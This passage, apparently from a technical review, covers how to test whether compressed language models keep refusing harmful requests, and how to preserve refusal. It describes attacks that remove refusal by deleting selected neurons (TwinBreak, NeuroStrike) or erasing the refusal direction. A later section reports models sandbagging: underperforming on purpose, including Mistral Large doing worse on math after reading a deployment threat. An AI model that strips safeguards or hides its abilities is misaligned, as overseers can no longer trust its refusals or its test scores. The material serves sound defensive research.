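Results vary so much between models and compression methods that you can't tell from published figures whether a particular compressed model still refuses. Anyone who plans to use one has to test it. The basic test is to give the original and compressed models the same prompts and see which responses change.

### Fixing the configuration

The tester should first match the setup users will run and hold constant everything that affects the model's output: the weights file, the number format of the key-value cache, the chat template (the markers around each message), the system prompt, the temperature and the serving software. The original model should run with the same settings, except those that compression changes. Otherwise, a missing chat marker could be mistaken for damage from quantization.

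The software used to run a compressed model can matter as much as the model's weights. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran a 4-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B in vLLM. Its average accuracy on ordinary tasks was 18%, compared with 57% for the original model. The same file lost much less accuracy in a spot check with another program, which suggests a bug in vLLM. A tester who used only the other program would have missed a failure that vLLM users would have encountered.

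Testers should also run the original model twice, to show how much its responses change without compression. Even at temperature 0, 16-bit arithmetic gives slightly different results when the hardware adds numbers in a different order. When Kübler and colleagues repeated a test of Llama 3.1 8B, 1.3% of its answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. When they changed the software, the type of GPU or the number of GPUs, 2.4% to 2.8% did.

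A model's response to the same harmful request can change between runs. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four models with 7 to 12 billion weights on 876 harmful requests, running each request 20 times per model, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labeled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Between 18% and 28% of the requests got more than one label across the 20 runs. At temperature 0 alone, 5% to 12% did, partly because the judge was inconsistent.

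One response per prompt is enough only at temperature 0. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the verdict from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1. Larsen recommends one sample per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more above that. In the most unstable case Prasad and Pal report, decisions changed on 53% of prompts at temperature 1. Testing at temperature 0 can still detect a large loss of refusals. When Xu and colleagues repeated some of their cache tests at temperature 0.6, the share of lost refusals stayed within five percentage points of the earlier result.

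### Choosing the prompts

**Plain harmful requests** show whether the model still refuses when nobody is trying to trick it. AdvBench has 520 of them and HarmBench 400, and StrongREJECT is another common set. All three were public by early 2024, so developers may have trained on them. A tester should therefore add newly written requests. Requests for copyrighted text need a separate score. Larsen found that 89% of them got inconsistent responses, compared with 22% of requests about hacking, so a few requests for song lyrics could hide a change in more serious refusals or be mistaken for one.

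The result of a safety test also depends on how the requests are worded. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) compares several forms of the same harmful requests, in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two. As its title indicates, testing only one standard wording underestimates how much a model's safety depends on phrasing.

**Adaptive attempts** are necessary because fixed prompts can miss differences in jailbreak resistance, as SkillSafe-Bench showed for merged models. The attacker should search for new attacks on each model and get the same number of attempts on each. An attack optimized for the original may fail on the compressed model even if that model is no harder to jailbreak. The tester can still pair the results by the underlying request, even though the final prompts are worded differently.

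**Harmless prompts that sound dangerous** measure over-refusal. XSTest has 250 of them, along with 200 unsafe prompts for contrast, and OR-Bench is much larger. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) combines HarmBench, StrongREJECT and XSTest with other sets, as is now typical.

The test should include any languages other than English that users will write in, because a calibration set of English web text contains little that would lead a compression method to preserve refusals in Hindi, for example. The ordinary tasks should include some that require a written answer, such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, because multiple-choice scores can remain high while the model's writing gets worse.

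### Scoring the responses

Someone or something then has to decide which responses are refusals, and this step can introduce larger errors than the compression itself.

Keyword matching takes the least compute of the methods for detecting refusals. One version, in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026), counts an attack as successful if the response has at least ten characters and contains none of 30 refusal phrases. This method counts gibberish as compliance, misses refusals in unusual words, and counts an apology followed by compliance as a refusal. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) shows that models differ widely in which refusal phrases they use. Compression can change the phrasing too, so the error may differ between the original and the compressed model.

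Most researchers now use a judge, which is either a trained classifier or a general language model given instructions. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) checked four judges against human labels for 596 responses. Precision is the share of flagged responses that people also labeled harmful, and recall is the share of truly harmful responses that the judge flagged. The last column, calculated from these figures, gives the attack success rate that each judge would produce for the same responses.

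| Judge | Precision | Recall | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (majority of three) | | | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

The three language-model judges are small, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so larger judges should do better. In *Single Canonical Prompts*, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a person judged 185 responses for unsafe compliance and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement).

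A tester who knows a judge's error rates can correct for them. If $t$ is the share of harmful responses the judge flags (its recall) and $f$ is the share of harmless responses it flags by mistake, then

$$\text{true rate} \approx \frac{\text{reported rate} - f}{t - f}$$

For the HarmBench classifier, Gao's figures imply that $f$ was about 0.16, which gives $(0.529 - 0.160)/(0.974 - 0.160) \approx 0.45$, the same rate people found. Gao suggests a simpler correction, multiplying the reported rate by precision, but this ignores the harmful responses the judge missed. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a more elaborate method that also accounts for both kinds of error.

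A judge's error rate on one set of responses may not apply to another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses, mostly to adversarial prompts, that the StrongREJECT classifier had scored as harmful. People agreed with the classifier in only 1,437 cases (22%). On a balanced selection of these responses, four other judges were right only slightly more than half the time, and combining them did not solve the problem. Judges would do better in ordinary use, because these responses exclude the plain refusals that StrongREJECT had recognized. But a similar problem can arise in adaptive testing, where an attacker who makes thousands of attempts and stops at the first response a judge flags as harmful will often have found a mistake by the judge.

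Some errors are especially likely with compressed models:

- **Gibberish.** Broken text needs a label of its own. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) uses separate labels for failure to understand the request and for unreadable text. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also has one for gibberish with harmful elements.
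- **Incapacity.** A response can be harmless because the model could not do the task. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) checked 200 answers in Chinese and Hindi that a judge had called non-harmful, from four models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Only 40% were real refusals. In 51.5%, the model had objected to the language or failed to produce a usable answer.
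- **A refusal followed by compliance.** When Gao put a refusal sentence in front of harmful text, the three language models changed their verdict to harmless in 39% to 88% of the cases they had flagged. The HarmBench classifier did so in 0.4%. If compression left a model's habit of apologizing intact but not its habit of stopping there, many judges would miss the change.
- **Unusual formatting.** The classifier that von Rad and colleagues used marked one refusal as harmful because the model had written it with numbers in place of letters, as the prompt had asked. It also passed some harmful answers that came without punctuation or inside a data format.
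- **Alarming words.** For harmless prompts, the judge should decide whether the model refused, not whether its answer is harmful. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that automated judges flagged 352 of 1,435 responses to harmless prompts, while people found 45 harmful.

A person should therefore read a sample of responses without knowing which model produced them or how the judge labeled them. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* gives a good example. One of the researchers labeled 240 responses from unpruned, pruned and healed models, spread evenly over four model families and over harmful and harmless prompts. The phrase-matching classifier matched 92% of these labels and slightly undercounted refusals. Reporting separate error rates for the original and compressed models would be even better.

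The reader also needs to know which subject or language was tested. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that LLM judges handle explicit violence better than advice in regulated fields such as finance, where the harm is harder to see.

### Comparing the models prompt by prompt

Suppose a tester gives the original and compressed models the same 200 harmful requests. The original refuses 190. The compressed model answers 20 of those 190, but refuses 4 of the 10 that the original answered. It refuses 174 in total, so the refusal rate has fallen from 95% to 87%.

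| | Compressed model refuses | Compressed model complies |
|---|---|---|
| Original refuses | 170 | 20 |
| Original complies | 4 | 6 |

The 176 requests on which the models agree say nothing about which one refuses more. Only the 24 flips do. If compression had no overall effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 4 is then

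$$p = 2\sum_{k=20}^{24}\binom{24}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{24} \approx 0.0015$$

so chance is an unlikely explanation. This is the exact form of McNemar's test. The factor of two covers splits in either direction. Kübler and colleagues leave it out because they look only for losses, which would give about 0.0008 here. They also provide a script that applies the test to results from the LM Evaluation Harness, a popular program for running benchmarks.

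A test that treated the two refusal rates as if they came from different prompts would give a $p$ of about 0.005. It would be less sensitive because it ignores how often the models agree. The size of the drop matters as well as its statistical significance. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about 3 to 13 percentage points, so the loss could be minor or serious.

With so few flips, the tester can also read both responses for each one. This means reading 48 responses instead of 400, and it lets the tester discard flips that are only scoring errors. The tester should still check a sample of the agreements, in case the judge missed flips.

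The refusal rate can stay almost unchanged while many responses flip between refusal and compliance, as happened in Mistral-7B with a 4-bit cache. If the flips in each direction cancel out, the paired test will show no difference. The tester should therefore report the number of flips in each direction and compare them with the flips between two runs of the original model.

A test can find no flips even when compression has removed some refusals. If compression removed 3% of refusals, a test of 100 prompts would still show no loss about 5% of the time, since $0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$. Finding no flips in 100 prompts therefore leaves a true rate of nearly 3% possible, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 prompts. These figures apply only to prompts like those in the test. Small tests also have trouble detecting moderate losses. Five flips toward compliance and none the other way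 give a two-sided $p$ of 0.06, so a real loss of five refusals in 100 would usually not be statistically significant.

Several samples from the same prompt do not count as separate prompts. It is better to calculate each model's refusal rate on each prompt and compare the rates with a permutation test, which Kübler and colleagues recommend for scores that are not simply right or wrong. For each prompt, the tester randomly decides whether to swap the two models' rates. The tester repeats this thousands of times and counts how often the average difference is at least as large as the observed one.

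Kübler and colleagues suggest removing prompts that never flip, because they use compute without adding information. They ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times on a test of 12,032 questions and found that the answers to 5,604 never changed between right and wrong. Dropping those questions removed only about a seventh of the flips in a 4-bit version. Similarly, a set of borderline harmful requests would detect changes in refusal efficiently. But it would exaggerate the overall loss of refusals and leave out the most blatant requests, where losing a refusal would be most alarming.

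### Cheap screens

A full test takes time, so a tester with dozens of compressed versions may want a quick way to find the suspicious ones. Perplexity and text quality are poor screens, because refusal rates can fall while both hardly change. The 20-prompt diagnostic for quantized caches helps the tester choose a repair after finding a loss of refusals.

Another option is to measure how far compression has moved the model's next-token probabilities. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, recommends total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability:

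$$\mathrm{TV}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v |p(v) - q(v)|$$

If the original model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.60 and "Sure" 0.40, and the compressed model gives them 0.45 and 0.55, the total variation between the two is 0.15. Across 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models, the share of positions where the most likely token changed was typically 1.05 times the average total variation. Reports on compressed models usually give the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is harder to interpret because the number of changed tokens implied by a given divergence varied fourfold between models and kinds of text.

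Felicio used ordinary text, and a small change there doesn't guarantee that refusal is intact. It would be more relevant to measure the total variation between the original and compressed models on the first token of responses to harmful requests. The probability of any group of tokens can change by no more than the total variation, so an average of 0.01 would mean that the chance of opening with a refusal had changed by at most one percentage point on average. The responses could still differ after the first token.

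Kadadekar proposes a screen specifically for refusal, the Refusal Template Stability Index. It tracks four features of how a model refuses:

- the share of refusals that use the most common opening
- the share of openings that are unique
- how evenly the refusals are spread over different openings (their entropy)
- the average length of a refusal

For each feature $i$, the index takes the size of the change from the original model, rescales it to $\phi_i$, which runs from 0 to 1 across the models in the study, and adds up the results:

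$$\mathrm{RTSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\,\phi_i$$

Each weight $w_i$ reflects how strongly its feature correlated with loss of refusal. Kadadekar sends any model with a score of 0.10 or more for direct safety testing. In his comparison of 45 compressed models, this rule flagged all ten whose refusals had fallen sharply while text quality held up, and put 23 in the low-risk group.

Those results come from the same data Kadadekar used to set the weights and the cutoff. The index did equally well when he left out one model at a time and recalculated the weights, but he did not choose new features or a new cutoff each time. Even setting aside this reuse of data, detecting ten out of ten is compatible with a true detection rate of 72%. The share of unique openings alone detected nine of the ten. The change in refusal rate detected only eight, which is puzzling because a fall in refusal is part of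 how Kadadekar defines a dangerous model.

Calculating the index also takes most of the work of a direct test, because the tester has to run the compressed model on harmful requests and identify the refusals. The scale depends on the other models in the comparison, so the cutoff of 0.10 has no fixed meaning in other comparisons. A high score is a reason to look more closely, but the direct test is still needed when the score is low.

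### Testing for suppression itself

Comparing two models shows whether refusal has changed, but not whether the original was suppressing an ability it still had. Testing a series of increasingly damaged models can reveal more. The tester might round a model's weights to 8, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 bits, or prune 5% to 50% of them. At each step, they measure refusal, over-refusal, ability on ordinary tasks and the usefulness of any harmful answers. Plotting refusal against ability, rather than against the number of bits, shows whether refusal declines before ability does.

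The series needs a control, because any damage might weaken refusal. For pruning, the tester can remove randomly chosen weights of the same kinds. For quantization, they can add random noise to the weights. They should adjust the amount until ordinary ability has fallen as far as it did under compression, and repeat the experiment with several random seeds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model keeps 95% of its mathematical ability after 4-bit rounding but only 60% of its refusals. If random noise that reduces mathematical ability equally leaves 93% of the refusals, the rounding has damaged refusal in particular.

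Random noise is a reasonable control for ordinary text. Felicio measured how far compression shifts the gap between the two most likely tokens, relative to the overall change in the probabilities. For every compression method, the average relative shift was between 0.92 and 1.01 times that from random noise. The control would test whether the same holds after harmful requests.

| Result | What it supports | What it doesn't show |
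|---|---|---|
| Refusal falls before ability, and the harmful answers are useful | The original was suppressing an ability it still had | Which parts suppressed it |
| Refusal falls, but the harmful answers are useless | The model is damaged more generally | That the original lacked the ability |
| Refusal and ability fall together | The damage is not selective | That there are no suppressive components, since even damage would weaken them too |
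| Compression weakens refusal more than random damage does | The method harms something that refusal needs | Whether calibration is to blame |
| Random damage weakens refusal just as much | Refusal is fragile in that model | That the compression method is safe |
| Refusal survives every step | The safety margin is wide, or backups take over | That training erased the ability |

To find out whether a compressed model refuses by a wide margin or has lost the ability to answer, the tester can disable refusal or supply the opening words of a compliant answer. If the model then gives a useful answer, it still had the ability. If the answer is poor, a separate coherence score helps to explain why. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* scored coherence in its pruning experiments on harmful answers, explanations of harm and trivia. A model that is incoherent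 only on harmful answers has lost something more specific than general language ability.

### Using noise to reveal hidden abilities

Adding noise to a model can also reveal sandbagging, which is deliberately doing badly on a test. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, reasoned that random damage should hardly ever make a model much better if it isn't sandbagging. But if the noise disrupts whatever makes a sandbagging model underperform, the model's score should rise before it falls as more noise is added.

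In one test, researchers added random noise to models' weights at 100 strengths, from barely noticeable to strong enough to make the models incoherent, and repeated this five times for each model. They divided each model's best score by its score without noise. This improvement ratio ranged from 1.00 to 1.14 for models that were answering as well as they could, and from 1.18 to 10.3 for models told to answer badly or trained to do so unless the prompt contained a password.

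In the most realistic test, Mistral Large came across a note saying that its developers would not deploy it if it did too well in mathematics. Nobody told it to underperform, and it got 66.6% of 30 easy problems right. Two of the noisy versions got all 30 right, and their written reasoning no longer mentioned the note.

The ratio can mislead. It uses the best score from hundreds of attempts, so luck raises it, especially with only 30 questions. A model that starts near 100% has little room to improve, so honest models that do well get a low ratio. A model told to get four-option questions wrong might score 10%. If noise merely made it guess, its score would rise to about 25%, giving a ratio of 2.5 without revealing any knowledge. A tester should therefore compare the best score with the score expected from guessing and confirm it on new questions.

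Noise worked much less well on models trained to hide their abilities more carefully. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to underperform, including one that imitated a weaker model, and another team tried to identify them. In a follow-up test with noise, the average improvement ratio was 1.09 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 where it was not. The difference was statistically significant but too small and inconsistent to identify individual cases. Models that were only prompted to sandbag had typically reached a ratio of about 2. An instruction in the prompt may be easier to disrupt than behavior trained into the weights.

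Training was more effective than noise. Training on one correct answer from a test restored all the sandbagging models to full performance on that test. Some models that weren't sandbagging improved too, so the method was better at recovering hidden ability than at proving that a model was sandbagging.

If adding noise to a model raises its score well above guessing, the model had an ability it wasn't using, but this doesn't show that it withheld the ability on purpose. If the score doesn't rise, the ability may still be there. Rounding the weights during quantization acts partly like random noise, so it could occasionally raise the score too. Tests of dangerous abilities on the original model might then underestimate what the compressed model can do, which is a reason to repeat them after compression.

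## Ways to keep refusal intact through compression

To keep a compressed model refusing, a developer can strengthen the original model first, change the compression method, or repair the result. Researchers have published methods of all three kinds, but they tested several against something other than ordinary compression, such as an attacker who deletes selected neurons.

### Before compression: spreading refusal out

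A model whose refusals depend on a few neurons can learn to refuse without them. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) disable those neurons during extra safety training, so that other parts of the model have to produce the refusals.

They find the neurons with TwinBreak, an existing attack on open-weight models. It runs pairs of nearly identical prompts through the model, one harmful and one harmless, and picks the 1% of MLP neurons in each layer whose activations differ most. It then disables these neurons and repeats the search, for five rounds in total.

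The extra training uses DPO on 1,000 safety examples and 1,000 harmless ones. The harmless examples train the model to prefer a normal answer over a refusal. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko freeze the selected neurons and disable them in five batches, starting with the most important, so that the model keeps some working refusals to build on. After training, they switch all the neurons back on.

The table shows results before and after this training. The first three columns give the average StrongREJECT score under attack. NeuroStrike is another attack that deletes neurons. The last column gives the share of harmful requests the models answered when the requests were reworded in ten fixed ways, including slang and role play.

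| Model | TwinBreak | NeuroStrike | Refusal direction erased | Reworded requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.50 → 0.05 | 0.80 → 0.08 | 42% → 13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.84 → 0.03 | 0.75 → 0.05 | 48% → 18% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.79 → 0.37 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 53% → 33% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.89 → 0.44 | 0.70 → 0.09 | 69% → 27% |

Some of the gain comes from the additional safety training alone. In Gemma, the same training with no neurons disabled lowered the TwinBreak score from 0.71 to 0.52, about 40% of the full improvement. Disabling random neurons was only slightly better (0.50), and disabling all the selected neurons from the start gave 0.38.

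The side effects look small. Of 100 harmless XSTest prompts, the models refused between 1 and 4 after training, compared with 2 to 5 before. But the training data included the other 150 harmless prompts from XSTest, so over-refusal could be worse on unfamiliar prompts. Scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by at most 3.7 points, and TruthfulQA scores rose by 9 to 14 points. These five tests are all multiple-choice, so they could miss damage to the models' writing.

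Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also ran TwinBreak for 15 rounds instead of 5, which raised the scores only to between 0.25 and 0.39. These scores may overstate the protection, because a model that has lost 15% of its neurons may write gibberish, and StrongREJECT gives gibberish a low score. They did not search for new jailbreak wordings for each model.

Ying, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mask2Shield*, use a similar idea but disable all the selected neurons at once, and only while the model practices refusing. On harmless prompts, the model has all its neurons and learns to match its original probabilities. The training minimizes

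$$\mathcal{L} = 5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}}^{\text{masked}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}$$

where the first term is the loss on refusals with the neurons disabled, and the second is the divergence from the original model on harmless answers. Most models took less than an hour to train on one GPU, using 600 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts.

Ying and colleagues then attacked each trained model, making a new selection of neurons to delete. Across ten models, the number of harmful answers to 313 requests fell from 80–279 to 1–44. In three of the models, training with the selected neurons disabled left 2 to 7 harmful answers, while training with random neurons disabled left 103 to 217.

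The test requests did not overlap with the training data. Accuracy in grade-school mathematics dropped from 33% to 26% in Gemma 7B and from 90% to 88% in Phi-4, but rose from 74% to 79% in Qwen2.5-7B. The check for over-refusal was weak because it only covered answers to 100 mathematics problems, which rarely sound dangerous. A search for refusal phrases in those answers found none.

One experiment tested whether the attacked model still made sense. Deleting 5% of the neurons that Ying and colleagues scored in a trained Llama 3.2 1B produced 18 harmful answers, and about a third of all its responses were invalid. Deleting 10% left no valid responses. Heavier deletion destroyed that model's ability to answer before it restored much compliance with harmful requests.

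Neither method has evidence from ordinary compression. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, did test their models under quantization. They give a model 100 steps of ordinary safety training, followed by a short stage of zeroth-order training, which estimates the gradient by trying out random changes to the weights:

$$g = \frac{f(\theta + \beta v) - f(\theta - \beta v)}{2\beta}\, v$$

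Here $f$ is the safety loss, $\theta$ the weights, $v$ a random direction and $\beta$ the size of the change. Repeating this over many directions lowers the average loss in a neighborhood around the weights instead of at a single point. The model should then keep refusing when rounding moves the weights elsewhere in that neighborhood. The researchers update only the layers where random noise and 4-bit rounding raise the safety loss most.

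The table shows attack success rates for Llama 3 8B on HarmBench.

| Training | 16 bits | 4-bit weights | 4-bit weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.7% | 21.0% | 25.7% |
| Ordinary safety training added | 6.7% | 9.0% | 14.7% |
| Zeroth-order stage added | 7.0% | 9.0% | 12.3% |

Ordinary safety training accounts for most of the improvement. The further drop from 14.7% to 12.3% is about seven requests out of 300, though the rate fell more with Llama Guard as the judge, from 25.0% to 17.7%. Ten zeroth-order steps also lowered average attack success more than ten extra steps of ordinary training did, so longer training alone doesn't explain the benefit. Whether choosing layers helps is less clear, because a version that updated every layer did better with 4-bit weights (6.7%) but worse with 4-bit weights and activations (14.0%).

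Average accuracy on 11 ordinary tasks fell from 67.8% to 66.5% during the ordinary safety training and then stayed the same. Liu and colleagues' main results don't cover over-refusal or adaptive attacks. Their training and test requests come from different collections.

### During compression: changing what the method preserves

The simplest change is to include refusals in the calibration data. In Chhabra and Khalili's tests, this made pruned models safer with little loss of ability. For a quantized key-value cache, the operator can keep the most sensitive layers at higher precision. A more ambitious approach is to change what the compression method minimizes.

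Many quantization methods extend AWQ's scaling from separate factors to a whole matrix $T$. Before rounding, they rewrite a layer's output as $WX = (WT)(T^{-1}X)$, where $W$ is the weights and $X$ the activations. They usually choose $T$ to keep the rounded model close to the original.

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, also push the rounded model away from the pretrained model, which has had no safety training:

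$$\mathcal{L} = D(p_{\text{chat}} \,\|\, p_{\text{quant}}) - \alpha\, D(p_{\text{pre}} \,\|\, p_{\text{quant}})$$

$D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and $\alpha$ is 0.75. The first term covers the 500 tokens with the highest probability under the chat model. The second covers the 500 tokens whose probabilities differ most between the chat model and the pretrained one.

They compared quantization using the contrastive loss with six other methods, rounding both weights and activations to 4 bits. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test, Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.6% before rounding, 57.5% with OSTQuant, the best of the other methods, and 60.1% with the contrastive loss. The contrastive loss raised the score above OSTQuant's by only 0.8 points in Llama-2 7B and 0.3 in Qwen2-7B, and both models had slightly lower average accuracy on ordinary tasks than with OSTQuant.

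Even the gain in Llama-3.1 is uncertain. The score ranged from 58.1% to 60.1% as $\alpha$ varied, with no steady trend, and the reported figure is the highest. A multiple-choice test can also miss a loss of refusal. Wee and colleagues measured attack success only in Qwen2-7B, where their method did best, and did not measure over-refusal or try adaptive attacks.

The calibration data consisted of 128 Wikipedia passages, so the test questions did not especially resemble it. But the chat and pretrained models probably differ mostly in style on encyclopedia text, so the loss may contain little information about refusal.

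The second term could also cause over-refusal. The loss keeps falling as the quantized model's probability for a token that the pretrained model preferred approaches zero, so Wee and colleagues are wrong to argue that, at $\alpha = 1$ and over the full vocabulary, the loss is smallest when the quantized model matches the chat model exactly. Suppose every response starts with either "Sure" or "Sorry", and the pretrained model starts with "Sure" 70% of the time and the chat model 10%. With $\alpha = 0.75$, an exact copy of the chat model has a loss of −0.77, while a model that says "Sure" only 1% of the time has a lower loss, −1.82. This may also explain why perplexity rose above 69,000 when the researchers set $\alpha$ to 1 and used every token. Restricting the terms to 500 tokens kept it near 8.4.

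Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, use quantization to repair damage from earlier fine-tuning. For each layer of the original aligned model, they train a linear probe, with weights $w$ and offset $b$, to separate harmful from harmless requests. They then quantize the fine-tuned model, choosing the scaling and clipping settings that minimize

$$(1-y)\,\lVert Wh - \hat{W}\hat{h}\rVert^2 + y\,\lambda \log\left(1 + e^{-(w\cdot\hat{h} + b)}\right)$$

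where $h$ is a layer's activation, hats mark quantized values, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the second term. For harmless requests ($y=0$), the formula keeps the layer's output close to what it was. For harmful ones ($y=1$), it moves the activation further onto the harmful side of the probe's boundary.

Llama-2 7B Chat gave harmful responses to 44.2% of requests after fine-tuning on a dataset that was one tenth harmful. Quantizing it to 8 bits with Q-realign cut this to 8.7%, while accuracy on a knowledge test fell only from 48.3% to 47.8%. With 4-bit weights, the harmful response rate was 13.6% and accuracy was 45.4%. When activations were also quantized to 4 bits, the harmful response rate fell to 2.9%, but accuracy fell to 28.4%, close to guessing, and the text became less coherent.

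Tan and colleagues compared Q-realign mainly with defenses against harmful fine-tuning, the best of which left 15.0% of responses harmful. That comparison doesn't show whether Q-realign would prevent losses caused by quantization itself. The harmful requests came from BeaverTails for calibration and from AdvBench for testing. Tan and colleagues report no test of over-refusal. This is a serious gap because Q-realign depends on a probe for harm, and the model might refuse a harmless request if the probe mistook it for a harmful one.

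### After compression: patching the damaged model

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, first measured how much different quantization methods reduced safety. Three of the methods also train the model on example conversations. The researchers gave each method ten harmless examples, ten harmful ones, or ten "indirect" ones, which contain no toxic request but encourage the model to comply with anything. The table shows attack success rates for Llama-2 7B Chat, whose rate was 0.3% before quantization.

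| Method | 8 bits, harmless | 4 bits, harmless | 4 bits, indirect | 4 bits, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 17.1% | 18.5% | 75.5% | 77.4% |
| LLM-QAT | 15.1% | 16.9% | 82.9% | 71.2% |
| QLoRA | 41.7% | 42.3% | 83.4% | 85.3% |

Rounding probably caused little of this damage, because the models were almost as unsafe at 8 bits as at 4. The training is a more likely cause, since even fine-tuning on harmless data can erode refusal. Fine-tuning the 16-bit model on the same ten examples would test this explanation. The harmful examples came from AdvBench, the same collection used for testing, which may have inflated the last two columns.

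AWQ, which involves no such training, did less damage. Under an attack that manipulates how the model picks its tokens, the attack's success rate rose from 29.8% to 39.1% at 8 bits and 42.4% at 4 bits.

To patch a quantized model, Q-resafe uses the original model, which still refuses, to build a set of preference examples, then trains the quantized model on them with DPO. It changes only the safety-critical weights, because the other quantized weights already preserve most of the model's ordinary ability and changing them would risk that ability for little benefit.

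Chen, Zhang and colleagues report that patched models are about as safe as they were before quantization, with little loss of usefulness. They judge usefulness by the quality of answers to general instructions, which doesn't directly test over-refusal. Wee and colleagues object that the patch needs specially prepared data and works only when the activations stay unrounded and some weights have higher precision than others. This extra precision reduces the saving from quantization.

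Other repairs add back the refusal direction or merge in weights from a safer model. Pruning the weights that support harmful answers also reduces compliance, but it can make a model refuse far too much.

### Whether a repaired refusal is any sturdier

A repair can restore a model's refusals without making them harder to remove. Q-resafe may have this weakness because it concentrates its changes in a small set of weights, which later compression might damage again.

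A model that looks safer than another when intact can be much less safe after an attack. Ying and colleagues cite earlier results in which Qwen2.5-7B with extra DPO safety training gave no harmful answers to 313 requests. An attack that deleted selected neurons raised the number to 245, close to the 279 for the model without that training. Mask2Shield's version gave 6 harmful answers when intact and 35 after the attack.

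Dashtbani and Dmitrienko found something similar with Circuit Breaker, a defense that redirects a model's activations when harmful content begins to form. It cut Llama 3 8B's compliance with reworded requests from 48% to 16%, slightly below the 18% achieved by Addition by Subtraction. But under NeuroStrike, the Circuit Breaker model scored 0.79, almost as high as the undefended model's 0.84, while the Addition by Subtraction model scored 0.03.

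These results suggest that training with neurons disabled spreads refusal out, although Dashtbani and Dmitrienko did not measure the spread directly. Whether this would help against ordinary compression depends on the kind of damage. Suppose a refusal signal is the sum of $n$ equal contributions, and compression changes each by a random 30%. If the errors are independent, the error in the total is about $30\%/\sqrt{n}$, or 3% with 100 contributions, so spreading refusal out would help a great deal.

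However, the errors may not be independent. If the calibration data contains no harmful requests, the compression method may treat the new contributions as just as dispensable as the old ones. A method that weakened each contribution by 30% would weaken the total by 30%, however many there were. Spreading refusal out therefore doesn't remove the need to include refusals in the calibration data.

Distillation and healing raise a further problem because they retrain the model. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko exclude harmful fine-tuning from their threat model, and Wei and colleagues found that even freezing the safety-critical weights did little to preserve refusal through longer fine-tuning.
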